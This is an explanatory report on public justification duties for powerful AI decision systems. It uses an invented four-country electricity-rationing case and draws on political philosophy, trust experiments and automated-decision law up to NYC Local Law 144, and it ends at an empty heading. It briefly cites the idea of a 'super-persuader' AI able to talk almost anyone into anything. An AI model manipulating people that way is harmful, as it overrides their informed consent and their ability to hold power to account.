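# Requiring a powerful AI to justify its major decisions in public: transparency duties and their limits

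## What the requirement asks, and of whom

A public justification requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that requires someone to publish each major decision of a powerful AI system and give everyone the decision affects, which could be the whole world, reasons why it was right or at least permissible. No country has adopted such a rule, but political philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether those who hold power must be able to defend their use of it in public.

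A powerful AI, in this report, is an AI system whose decisions bind or seriously affect many people who cannot easily avoid them. Power in this sense does not depend on intelligence. A crude scoring program has a good deal of it if every bank in a country uses the program to refuse loans, while a program that beats every living chess player has none. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, lists systems of roughly this kind already in use. Governments use them to allocate healthcare and welfare and to shape decisions on who stays in jail before trial, and companies use them to judge creditworthiness and price insurance. The full requirement would also cover still hypothetical systems that settle matters for several countries at once.

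### An invented case: rationing electricity

Suppose that four countries, Arvia, Brena, Corva and Dessa, share one electricity grid. A dry year has emptied the reservoirs and a gas pipeline has failed. On a cold day the four together need 60 gigawatts, and the power stations can deliver 51. The governments quarrelled over every earlier cut, so they have handed the rationing to an AI system. A company built it and the joint grid operator runs it. Each evening the system sets how much power each country may draw the next day, and the switches follow without a human signature. One evening it produces this:

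| Country | Need (GW) | Cut (GW) | Share of need lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Brena | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| Corva | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| Dessa | 10 | 6 | 60% |

In Arvia, Brena and Corva, the cut affects a few factories. In Dessa, it leaves most people without heating for much of the day, closes the schools and forces hospitals to run on diesel generators. The rationing system set the cuts by minimising the estimated loss of economic output across the four countries, and Dessa, which has little industry, loses the least output for each gigawatt cut. Dessans have no other supplier. The system is therefore a powerful AI, although it need not be superhuman in any respect.

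### The parts of the duty

Anyone drafting this requirement as law would have to decide who owes the duty, which decisions trigger it, what the published justification must contain, who it is for, when it must appear, what may stay secret, and who checks compliance.

The legal duty to justify decisions has to rest on the company that built the AI system or on the grid operator that uses it. The system could write the justifications itself, and probably would because that is faster, but nobody can fine it or vote it out of office. The company knows how the model works, while the operator chose the goal of protecting output and can change it. If the law names both without dividing the work between them, Dessa's government can expect each to refer it to the other.

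The trigger is the test that determines which of the system's many decisions fall under the duty. The system corrects the flow of power thousands of times an hour, sets one ration a day, and pursues a goal that officials fixed months earlier. Requiring a justification for every correction would produce more than anyone could read, but requiring one only for the daily ration would leave out the officials' choice of goal, which affected Dessa most.

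The operator might publish only the ration, or add the goal and the forecasts, or also explain why it rejected the alternatives. One obvious alternative is an equal cut of 15 per cent everywhere, under which Dessa would have lost 1.5 gigawatts instead of 6. Lazar, who grounds duties of explanation in democratic values, is less strict than the public justification requirement on two points. He wants the powerful to be able to explain themselves when called on, and he allows an account of the whole decision system to replace an account of each decision.

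The audience could be Dessa's government, every household in Dessa, the people of all four countries, or anyone who cares to read. Factory workers in Arvia have a stake too, since a more equal split would leave them with less power. If the operator publishes its reasons before the cut, Dessans can object while the ration could still change, but consulting a wide audience takes time and the operator must set a ration by midnight. If it publishes afterwards, it can act quickly, but Dessans can only complain about a cold day they have already had. The operator could also publish the rule in advance and the reasons for each ration later, which is probably the most it can do in an emergency.

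Some of the material will be dangerous to publish, such as a map of the substations that keep the hospitals running, and the company will want to keep its model from competitors. Freedom-of-information laws, which give citizens access to official documents, have long dealt with such conflicts. Under these laws, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005, revised 2021) describes, officials may refuse a document, release it after a delay, or show it only to certain people. Each option makes checking, the last part of the duty, more important, because if nobody outside the operator can see the withheld material, the operator is the only judge of its own reasons. A court, a regulator or an auditor could do the checking, and Dessans would want to know whether that body can overturn the ration or only criticise it.

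### Transparency, explanation and justification

Transparency means making information about a decision or a decision-maker available to others. An explanation is an account of how and why a decision came about. A justification is an account of why the decision was right or permissible. These are easy to confuse, and the ration for Dessa shows how much they can differ.

Suppose the operator puts everything online: the forecasts, the meter readings, the code, and the billions of numbers that make up the model. A Dessan who downloads it all still does not know why her heating is off, though the operator could hardly have disclosed more.

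Suppose instead that the operator releases no data and issues one sentence, saying that the system minimised lost output and that a gigawatt produces the least output in Dessa. She now has a true explanation, but with so little transparency she has to take it on trust. She does not yet have a justification, because she can reply that output is the wrong thing to protect when people are freezing, and the operator has given her no answer to that.

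Or suppose the operator withholds the data and the workings, but defends the ration by arguing that Dessa closed its reserve power stations two years ago to save money, and agreed by treaty to take the first cuts in any shortage in return for cheap imports. This may well justify the ration. But the system never used the treaty, so the operator still hasn't explained how the system arrived at the ration.

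Lazar defines explaining an act as communicating information that enables a given audience to reach a justified understanding of it, so a feeling of having understood is not enough. The choice of audience matters for a public duty, because a text that satisfies an engineer may be impenetrable to everyone else. Lazar also divides the defence of power into three questions: whether it serves the right ends, whether the powerful use it in the right way, and whether they have the right to use it at all. The treaty argument mainly addresses the first. A Dessan could accept it and still ask who authorised a grid operator to let a machine decide. Lazar's "publicity requirement" is that the governed be able to tell whether power over them is used legitimately and with authority, so it concerns the second and third questions more than the merits of any single ration.

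### Bentham, Kant and Rawls

In *On Publicity*, the English jurist Jeremy Bentham wrote that secrecy is "an instrument of conspiracy" and ought not to be the system of a regular government. Bentham was a founder of utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one that produces the most happiness. The chapter is part of an essay on the procedure of political assemblies, dated to 1791 in the *Works of Jeremy Bentham*, which he wrote with the British Parliament and the National Assembly of France in mind. He later described the public as a kind of tribunal that cannot command its rulers but can influence them by judging what they do. He allowed exceptions to publicity, such as in elections, where he generally favoured the secret ballot because an open vote exposes the voter to pressure from private interests.

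John Stuart Mill thought that publicity does good even when the audience judges poorly. He argued that people who know they must account for their conduct tend to act in ways of which "at least some decent account can be given". The mechanism is less direct with an AI system. Mill relied on people who fear blame and think ahead about what they will say. In the electricity case, those people are the officials who set the goal, so publicity would have to work through them.

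Immanuel Kant, in "Perpetual Peace" (1795), proposed a publicity test that can be applied without making anything public. It tests the maxim of an action, the principle on which someone acts. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the agent could not openly declare its maxim without defeating their own purpose. One of Kant's examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced this principle, the small states would unite or rival powers would compete for the same land, and the plan would fail. Kant took that as a sign that the plan is unjust.

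Kant's publicity test can show that a maxim is wrong but not that it is right because, as Kant himself noted, whoever has decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that the stronger a despot is, the more maxims pass. This is a problem for applying the test to powerful AI. An operator that controls every switch could lose nothing by announcing that the weakest country always freezes first.

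Whether a maxim passes Kant's publicity test also depends on how broadly it is worded. A police force cannot publish the date of a planned raid on the local mafia, because the mafiosi would hide, yet nobody thinks the raid is unjust. It can publish the broader principle that it sometimes raids criminals without warning. Kant did not say how broadly a maxim must be worded, and almost any maxim passes if the wording is broad enough. Anyone who writes a publication duty for AI faces the same problem, and must decide whether the operator has to publish the rationing rule or each individual ration.

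Henry Sidgwick, another utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view to Kant's in 1874. He held that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, because ordinary people would misapply a complicated moral rule if they knew it. He added that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. An operator who sincerely believed that protecting output was best for everyone, and that Dessans would never accept it, could find support in Sidgwick for saying nothing. The legal scholar David Luban, quoted in the Stanford entry, replies that justifying such secrecy requires some reason to think leaders are wiser than the public, and the way leaders get their positions may not provide one.

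Brad Hooker notes in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that the demand for publicity is now most often associated with the American philosopher John Rawls, who traced it back to Kant. Bentham wanted officials to publish what they did, while Rawls was concerned with the kind of reasons they give. His doctrine of public reason holds that those who exercise political power should justify it only by reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, may reasonably be expected to endorse. On this view, a Christian who opposes legal abortion must offer reasons that do not depend on her faith. Critics answer that people disagree about political values nearly as much as about religion, so it is hard to say which reasons they share. For example, "protect economic output" sounds neutral and secular, but a Dessan might still reasonably reject it.

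Rawls also wanted the rules of a just society to be public. The rules should not depend on anyone being ignorant of them, and people should be able to find out what the rules require and verify that others comply. G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, objected that justice is often possible without this. In wartime Britain everyone was expected to "do his bit", and an honest effort was enough, though no one could have said exactly how much was required. The Stanford entry sketches a reply on Rawls's behalf: vague and uncheckable standards are tolerable when they ask little of people compared with the good they do, but less tolerable as the burden grows. By that measure, a ration that takes 60 per cent of a country's power needs a standard that outsiders can check.

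### Present law and two early proposals

Existing law covers parts of the requirement. Some statutes give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them, some rules make public bodies record the automated systems they use, and some newer laws make AI developers disclose safety information. None of them requires anyone to justify every major AI decision to everyone it affects.

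Early plans for governing very advanced AI did not ask for this either, although they mentioned the public. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by three of the company's leaders, dealt with future systems "dramatically more capable" than a human-level machine. It called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and of decisions about deploying them, and for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems. The authors admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for such decisions. They were more definite about an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment.

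OpenAI proposed an agency to do the checking but left the content of the duty open. The trigger also differed, because the agency's authority would have depended on a system's capability or the computing power behind it, and the post asked regulators to leave weaker models alone. The program that rations electricity among four countries might well have fallen below that threshold.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford observed in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020; first version 2016) that superintelligent AI could undermine legitimacy, consent, political participation and accountability. Their example for consent was a "super-persuader", a system able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Agreement obtained by such a system would prove little, and they suggested that consent might count only if the human party had a qualified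 AI adviser. The same worry applies to published reasons, since a justification may convince everyone because of its author's skill at persuasion.

They wrote, however, that a good governing process would need wisdom and technical understanding, speed and decisiveness, and the ability to adapt rules and norms. They did not list a duty to give public reasons, which would tend to conflict with speed, although they accepted slowing development as an alternative to deciding faster. They also considered a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI and bears her share of the risk without having agreed to it. They concluded from her case that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits, but not that anyone owes her an account of the decisions.

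## Why the exercise of power is thought to need public reasons

Sharing the benefits of AI with people does not replace giving them an account of its decisions, and a separate argument is needed to show that they can demand one. Lazar offers the fullest such argument. He starts from power, moves through legitimacy and authority, and reaches explanation only at the end, so a sceptic can reject the argument at several steps.

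### From power to explanation

Lazar says that A has power over B if A can shape B's prospects, options and attitudes and B cannot do the same to A. He holds that such one-way power is always suspect, even when its holder is good, because it conflicts with three values. It threatens B's liberty, because A might wrongly interfere with her. It undermines relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members treat one another as moral equals, because A stands above B. And if A has power over everyone else as well, the society loses collective self-determination, because it no longer runs its own affairs.

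A good enough result can outweigh these complaints, but only if no less objectionable method would have achieved something comparable, and even then the powerful still have something to answer for. Lazar would rather remove the complaints than outweigh them, and he thinks two standards can do this. The first, procedural legitimacy, concerns how the powerful act. It requires limits on what they may do, known rules that they apply consistently, and contestability, which means that people affected by a decision can challenge it and have it overturned if it is wrong. The second, proper authority, concerns who holds power, and those who govern can get this authority only through democratic authorisation.

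Some exercises of power don't have to meet either standard. In an earlier draft of the paper, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar makes an exception for decisions that belong to one person alone, such as some gifts and some choices about relationships. The standards are also less strict when little is at stake. Neither condition applies to a system that rations electricity for four countries.

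The next premise is that legitimacy and authority both depend on publicity. Legitimacy does because nobody can hold an operator to a rule unless they can find out whether it followed the rule. Lazar goes further and claims that people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals do not have equal relations with them, since a social relation consists partly in how the people in it understand it. A reader could accept only the weaker claim that such people have no assurance of equality and still want publicity.

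His argument about authority relies on a comparison with consent. Consent counts for little if the person giving it doesn't know what she is agreeing to, and other people need to be able to see that she has given it. If you lend a friend your car while you go abroad and tell nobody else, a neighbour who sees the friend driving off has good reason to stop him. People can also withdraw consent, which is hard if they don't know what is in force.

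Lazar then imagines a town that deputises 100 residents as special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them directly, and nobody keeps a record. One of them orders you to pick up a piece of litter that you did not drop. An order from a real constable would give you some reason to obey and passers-by a reason not to interfere, but this constable has no way of showing that he is one. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority, because a constable's authority over you depends partly on your knowing, or reasonably believing, that he has it.

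The objection that the constable does have the authority and merely can't prove it makes little difference to the person holding the litter. A more serious limit is that a badge or a public register would solve the whole problem without giving a reason for any particular order. The case therefore supports publishing who decides and by what right, but not why they decided as they did.

Lazar also argues that those who govern act in the public's name and with its resources, so the values they act on become partly the public's own. He describes someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they were right. A community that hands its decisions to a model nobody understands is in a similar position, even if the decisions are good.

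The last step in the argument is that citizens need an explanation of how decisions came about and who made them, so that they can tell whether power over them is legitimate and authorised. Lazar says the explanation should be one that a reasonably competent citizen can follow. He doesn't require a technical account of the model's inner workings, which nobody could supply for many systems.

### To the public, and on demand

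On this argument, the powerful owe explanations first to the political community and only second to the individuals they decide about. Suppose Dessa's ration was right on its merits, but nobody had authorised the grid operator to let a machine set it. Dessans might have little to complain about as recipients of the decision. Everyone in the four countries would still have a complaint, because someone was governing them without their permission, so an Arvian who kept her heating could demand an explanation just as a Dessan could.

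The same reasoning narrows the duty. A person outside the community has a weaker claim to a justification, even if the decision hurts her badly, and Lazar would not expect an army to explain itself to its enemies. How strong a claim the girl in Azerbaijan has therefore depends largely on whether the AI system governs her or merely exposes her to risk. A requirement to justify decisions publicly, potentially to the whole world, needs more support than he provides.

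Because the community is the main audience, Lazar asks only that explanations, or the materials for them, be available on demand, and an explanation of the whole system is often enough. A social media company's decision to promote or bury one post is trivial, but millions of such decisions shape public debate, so the company has more reason to explain its system than each decision. In the electricity case, he might accept a public rationing rule, good records and a duty to answer questions. But people can only ask about decisions they have heard of, so a duty to explain on demand needs at least a duty to announce decisions.

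Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, also distinguishes between single decisions and whole systems. His main example is the AI company Anthropic, which trains its models on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. Publishing the principles lets outsiders debate the general rules behind a model, but it reveals little about how the model reached a particular answer. Abiri also objects that a private company drafted the document. This objection would stand even if the company could explain every answer perfectly, because it concerns the company's authority to choose the principles. He proposes that citizens draft a constitution instead, through public hearings and assemblies.

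### Why a good defence is not enough

Lazar argues that people need more than a public justification of a decision. If the operator showed Dessans only that the ration was right, this "mere justification" would leave them, as the treaty argument did, unable to tell whether the operator had followed a proper procedure or had the authority to decide.

Lazar's other, more practical reason is that an unjustified decision has no sound justification to publish but still has an explanation, which people may need most in such cases. Investigators learned what was wrong with Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent out mistaken welfare debts, from an account of the rule it applied. A law that required the operator only to justify each decision would encourage it to defend its worst decisions and would leave the public without the facts to judge the defence. If Lazar is right, the public justification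 requirement must cover explanations as well.

### Claims of the individual

Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the person affected by a decision. She recalls Josef K., the main character of Franz Kafka's *The Trial*, who is arrested and executed without learning the charge. Her real example is Washington, D.C., which set out to improve its schools in 2009 and introduced a model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. After the city fired colleagues of hers, the maths teacher Sarah Bax asked how it could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

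In Vredenburgh's terms, Josef K. and the teachers lacked informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them, and get mistakes corrected. This need is most pressing in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as a criminal court or a welfare system. She thinks such an interest justifies a right only if the right would protect it better than the alternatives and impose a tolerable burden.

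One alternative is to give people the facts and let them look for wrongdoing. She argues against this with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most rejected applicants have no lawyer in the family, and a colour on a test would mean nothing to them unless the employer also explained why it thought the test was relevant.

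The cost of useful explanations is a harder problem. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, an accurate one may be too hard to follow, and writing one for each person would be prohibitively expensive. Vredenburgh therefore asks for a high-level description of the rules and the main reasons for them, along with experts who help people use it free of charge, much as caseworkers do in welfare offices. The institution can keep its complicated model and explain it through a simpler approximation. She accepts that even this will not work for some models. If such a model distributes serious harms and leaves people no chance to learn how to comply, the right to explanation she defends forbids its use.

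In practice, Vredenburgh's proposal differs from Lazar's view mainly in timing. A hospital manager in Dessa needs to know the rationing rule early enough to buy diesel. An inquiry by elected representatives six months later might satisfy Lazar, but it would not help the manager. Vredenburgh also distinguishes her proposal from public justification, which would require reasons that all citizens should find reasonable. She asks only for the rule and some information about why it is appropriate.

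Reuben Binns does make the stronger demand. When a bank's automated system refuses someone a loan, the bank may say that its model has predicted defaults well, and the applicant may reply that a mere correlation is no ground for refusing her. If the bank's standards always prevail, accountability becomes a formality, but if the applicant's do, she can veto a good system. To resolve this, Binns uses Rawls's idea of public reason, under which the bank must defend both its evidence and its values on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. Complainants must meet the same standard, so a tenant who used to get preferential treatment because of his religion has no public reason to object when a landlord's new system stops giving it.

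Lazar is open to this but thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on the record, where people can object to them. His version would be much easier to enforce, because a regulator can check whether the operator published its reasons but can hardly check whether every reasonable Dessan could accept them.

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) grant that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but consider a general right to them often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. They reject, for most cases, a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, and they also reject a right based on public reason. Their criticism applies more directly to Vredenburgh and Binns than to Lazar, because the duty Lazar defends could hold even if no individual had a right to enforce it.

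### If the system works

The philosopher Alex John London raised the best-known objection with an example from medicine. A sensible patient would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over a less effective one that comes with a good explanation. Doctors gave people aspirin for some seventy years before anyone found out how it relieves pain, and it would have been cruel to make patients wait. In the electricity case, an opaque system might forecast shortages better than any system that people can understand. Insisting on the weaker system could cause a hospital blackout that kills patients.

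Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems. She therefore recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes rather than by explanations.

Lazar first replies that if good results were all that mattered, nobody would have reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator. He then points out that in medicine, researchers can test a treatment in controlled trials, patients in a good health system have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Often none of this holds when an institution uses AI to govern. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial because a program predicts he would be rearrested if released, nobody can ever find out whether the prediction was right.

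Part of London's objection still holds. The grid operator can compare each forecast of demand with the next day's meter readings, and if the forecasts keep proving accurate, the public probably doesn't need to know how the model makes them. But meter readings can't show that lost output is the right thing to minimise. The operator can also explain that choice without simplifying the model, so the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explanation doesn't apply to it.

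### Whether humans do any better

John Zerilli and several co-authors have asked whether critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. A judge may believe she weighed the evidence when tiredness or dislike of the defendant actually swayed her, and her written reasons may be a respectable story she put together afterwards. If societies let judges decide who goes to jail, it seems odd to reject a machine for being equally opaque, especially if it makes fewer mistakes.

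Lazar thinks this view of human reasoning is too gloomy, but his main reply doesn't depend on that. The public mostly needs to know an institution's procedure, its evidence, its stated rationale, its treatment of similar cases, and the authority of the person who made the decision. Officials can document all of these without analysing their private motives, and the operators of an AI system can do the same. Vredenburgh reaches a similar position by arguing that bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms, so the right applies to both.

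There may also be good grounds for treating the machine more strictly. Lazar notes that the head of the company behind COMPAS, a program used in American decisions on pre-trial detention, could tell the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness and so affect cases in dozens of jurisdictions. A judge with strange ideas about fairness affects only her own courtroom. If the duty to explain grows with power, applying the same standard to both will require more explanation for COMPAS than for the judge.

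The reply is weaker on one point, because records do not prove that the stated reasons produced the decision. A file can correctly record the procedure and the official rationale even though the official acted on a hunch. The public can still use the file to check whether the decision followed the rules.

### Right acts that nobody could defend in public

Sidgwick raised a more radical challenge by claiming that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended this claim in 2010 as "esoteric morality". If the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, and secrecy changes the consequences, some acts will be right only as long as hardly anyone knows about them.

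The rationing system might secretly give one clinic more electricity than the rules allow so that it can complete a long operation. The extra electricity would save the patient, and nobody else would notice the loss. If the operator announced the exception, every clinic and factory would demand one too, and rationing would collapse. A utilitarian could conclude that the exception is right only if it stays secret. A duty to publish would then force the operator to choose between letting the patient die and letting rationing collapse.

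The philosopher Bernard Williams mocked this outlook as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because it suits an elite that applies a theory it keeps secret from the people it rules. In *Publicity in morality*, a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Hooker maintains that moral rules must be fit for public acknowledgement, so that people can use them to justify their conduct to one another. A committed utilitarian will object that this assumes the point in dispute.

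Lazar's framework suggests an answer that doesn't require refuting utilitarianism. Even if the exception for the clinic was right, the operator may not have had the authority to make it. A corrupt operator who diverted power to a friend's factory would also keep quiet, and the public could not tell the two cases apart. So a society can have good reason to forbid secret exceptions while admitting that a few would be right. But Lazar can't say that every such act is wrong, since he allows that a sufficiently important end can excuse unauthorised power. The four governments might do best to announce in advance that the operator may make emergency exceptions and must account for them later.

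### Whether reasons make people accept decisions

Many people also argue for openness because it makes decisions easier to accept. This argument concerns perceived legitimacy, which surveys can measure, and a government can be widely seen as legitimate without being so. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) closely links perceived and actual legitimacy by tying legitimacy to whether people can recognise power as rightful, and on that basis calls opacity a "legitimacy defect". It relies on procedural justice research, which has found that people more readily accept even unfavourable decisions when authorities explain them intelligibly.

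*Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) argues that more openness does not always produce more acceptance. It describes a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain* in which an official types in a claimant's details, waits, and announces, "Computer says no." If she turned the screen round to show the claimant an incomprehensible algorithm, she would be fully transparent, but the scene would be even more absurd.

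Full openness in their sense would cover the officials' discussions of the goal, the programmers' deliberations, the training data, the source code and the records of use. They expect it to backfire. Officials who are being watched avoid asking questions that might sound stupid, which is especially dangerous with a technology they barely understand. The relevant facts get lost in the mass of material. People who can't read the code may suspect that the code they are shown isn't the real code. And people who see how decisions are made may be disappointed, because the process is usually messy.

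So de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht prefer that the public be given reasons. Officials would defend the goals they gave the system, and the system would explain its results in plain language. A bank's system might tell a customer how much collateral she needs for a loan and what percentage of borrowers with less collateral have defaulted. She would also learn who is accountable and how to appeal. Auditors and researchers could still see the rest.

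The paper responds to the worry that officials will invent attractive reasons for their decisions afterwards by citing a study of European Union lobbyists, which cast doubt on the idea that powerful people behave very differently in private. But lobbyists have to persuade people who can refuse them, whereas an operator with complete control does not. The paper reports no experiment of its own and acknowledges that its analysis rests on many "assumptions and guesses".

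Some experimental evidence supports their preference for reasons. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* describes two representative survey experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. The first, with 717 participants, compared explanations of the procedure, explanations of the rationale, and a combination of the two. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap*, find that giving reasons makes public decisions seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that explanations significantly narrow the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions.

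The experiment in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) is probably the most relevant to people in Dessa's position, because all 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected personal experiences bearing on the policies, and an interactive display showed them beside the predicted support for each policy. In the randomised comparison, using the display increased perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's views. However, participants were learning about one another. A moving story from a laid-off worker in Corva could reconcile a Dessan to her ration without telling her how the operator set it or whether the operator had the right to do so.

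Frank disclosure can lower trust. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used a survey experiment about AI in welfare, taxation and bail. Some participants read only about the benefits of AI. Others also read about one of three risks, which were that government would come to depend on AI, that people might be unable to contest its decisions fully, or that its workings are opaque. Trust in government and people's sense of control fell when the text emphasized such risks. An operator that admits how little it understands its own model may therefore be trusted less than if it had made a smoother statement, so high trust is weak evidence that an operator has told people what they need to know.

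Some resistance to AI decisions may have little to do with the reasons given for them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people saw AI as a less legitimate decision-maker than humans. Participants considered AI more legitimate when it supported human officials, but consistently judged decisions by AI alone illegitimate. The electricity system acts without a human signing off on its decisions, so Dessans might reject its authority even if they understood and accepted its reasons for the ration.

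## Which decisions count as major

A law that requires reasons only for major decisions must define "major" in terms that a grid operator can apply under a deadline and a court can check afterwards. Drafters could base the definition on how much a decision affects any one person, how many people it affects, how much money is at stake, whether it can be reversed, or how novel it is.

A test based on the effect on one person would count a power cut to a single house as major if someone there depends on a ventilator and the operator knows it. Counting the people affected is easier, but it would rank a one-minute interruption to a million households above that power cut. Financial loss is easier still to measure, but it understates harm to people who have little money. A financial threshold would tend to miss blackouts in Dessa, which has little industry.

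Irreversibility matters partly because reasons published after a patient has died are of little use to the patient, whereas the operator can give back a gigawatt of power the next day. A novelty test would cover the officials' choice of goal and any later change to it, but it would miss routine injustice. If the system leaves Dessa cold every winter, that is no longer new by the second year. Combining the tests doesn't solve the problem, because the law would cover far too many decisions if passing any one test were enough, and it would exclude the ventilator case if a decision had to pass all five.

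### Three legal thresholds

Existing laws on automated decisions mostly look at the effect on one person, but also at how much of the decision the machine made. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Businesses must comply with the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The main duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) begin on the same day.

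| Law | The machine's part in the decision | The effect that counts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision rests "solely" on automated processing | Legal effects, or effects that are similarly significant |
| California | The technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making | Providing or denying finance, housing, education, work or pay, or healthcare |
| Colorado | The output "materially" influences the decision | Access, price or terms in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare or essential government services |

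The European wording can cover harms that nobody foresaw, but a company may not know whether it applies until a court rules. The American lists are more predictable but leave gaps. For example, Colorado's list includes insurance, but California's definition of a significant decision, as quoted by the payments news site PYMNTS, does not.

California narrowed its rules while drafting them. An early version, recorded in AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), also covered scores that a human used as a key factor in a decision. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists further cuts made after public comment. One cut removed "extensive profiling" as a trigger for risk assessments. That term had covered behavioural advertising and the profiling of people at work, in education and in public places. The campaign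 group Consumer Watchdog objected in *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* that a company could now claim a human was in control when someone merely signed off hundreds of automated decisions a day.

The final rules partly address this. According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a human reviewer counts only if they understand and evaluate the output, consider other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. But a person who approves 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that the person didn't evaluate the output.

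Colorado's threshold is lower. An output counts if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Businesses must tell people whenever they use such a system, but a prominent public notice is enough. To limit paperwork, the law requires them to explain the system's role only after an adverse outcome, within thirty days. The law excludes search, advertising and content moderation, although moderation is Lazar's example of individually trivial decisions that matter collectively. The EU, by contrast, requires online platforms to file reasons for each moderation decision in a public database.

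Colorado's law may take some time to have any effect. The Legal 500 reports that an April 2026 court order bars the state's attorney general from pursuing violations that occur before the court rules on an upcoming request to block enforcement, or within two weeks after that ruling. The order does not strike down the law.

Dessa's ration would probably escape all three laws, although it affects far more people than any loan decision. The laws apply to systems that use personal data to make decisions about individuals, whereas the rationing system uses forecasts to make decisions about countries. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to covering it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski 2026) shows that the article doesn't require full automation and gives a right to an explanation to people who consider that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety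 or fundamental rights, as a Dessan without heating might. However, the article exempts high-risk systems that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and a rationing program that wasn't a safety component would probably not count as high-risk.

### When a score is the decision

An operator can also avoid a trigger by saying that its system only advises. The German credit agency SCHUFA tried this after a bank refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind its negative report. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that the banks made the decisions.

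The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. The Court applied three conditions. There must be a decision, which the Court read broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which the scoring did. And it must affect the person significantly, which it did because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

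The Court argued on practical grounds that any other reading would leave a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ any information about the logic of the score. The bank would have to, but it generally wouldn't have that information. By the same argument, a grid operator couldn't avoid the duty to explain its ration by calling it a recommendation and having an official approve it every evening without looking.

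Under this test, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how strongly the recipient draws on it. The same score could therefore be a decision when it goes to a bank that always follows it and only advice when it goes to a bank that weighs it against other evidence. A scoring company may not know which kind of bank it is supplying, so a law built on this test should probably require the recipient to report how often it departs from the score.

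When the people who owe a duty also decide whether it applies, outsiders may be unable to tell who has broken it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit and a notice to applicants. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, explain that a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score and an interview equal weight therefore appears to have no duty to publish either document. When 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These figures do not show how many of the other employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit may have concluded that its tool was not covered. The state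 comptroller has since criticised the city's enforcement, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warns employers to expect a stricter approach.

### Fifty years of "major Federal actions"

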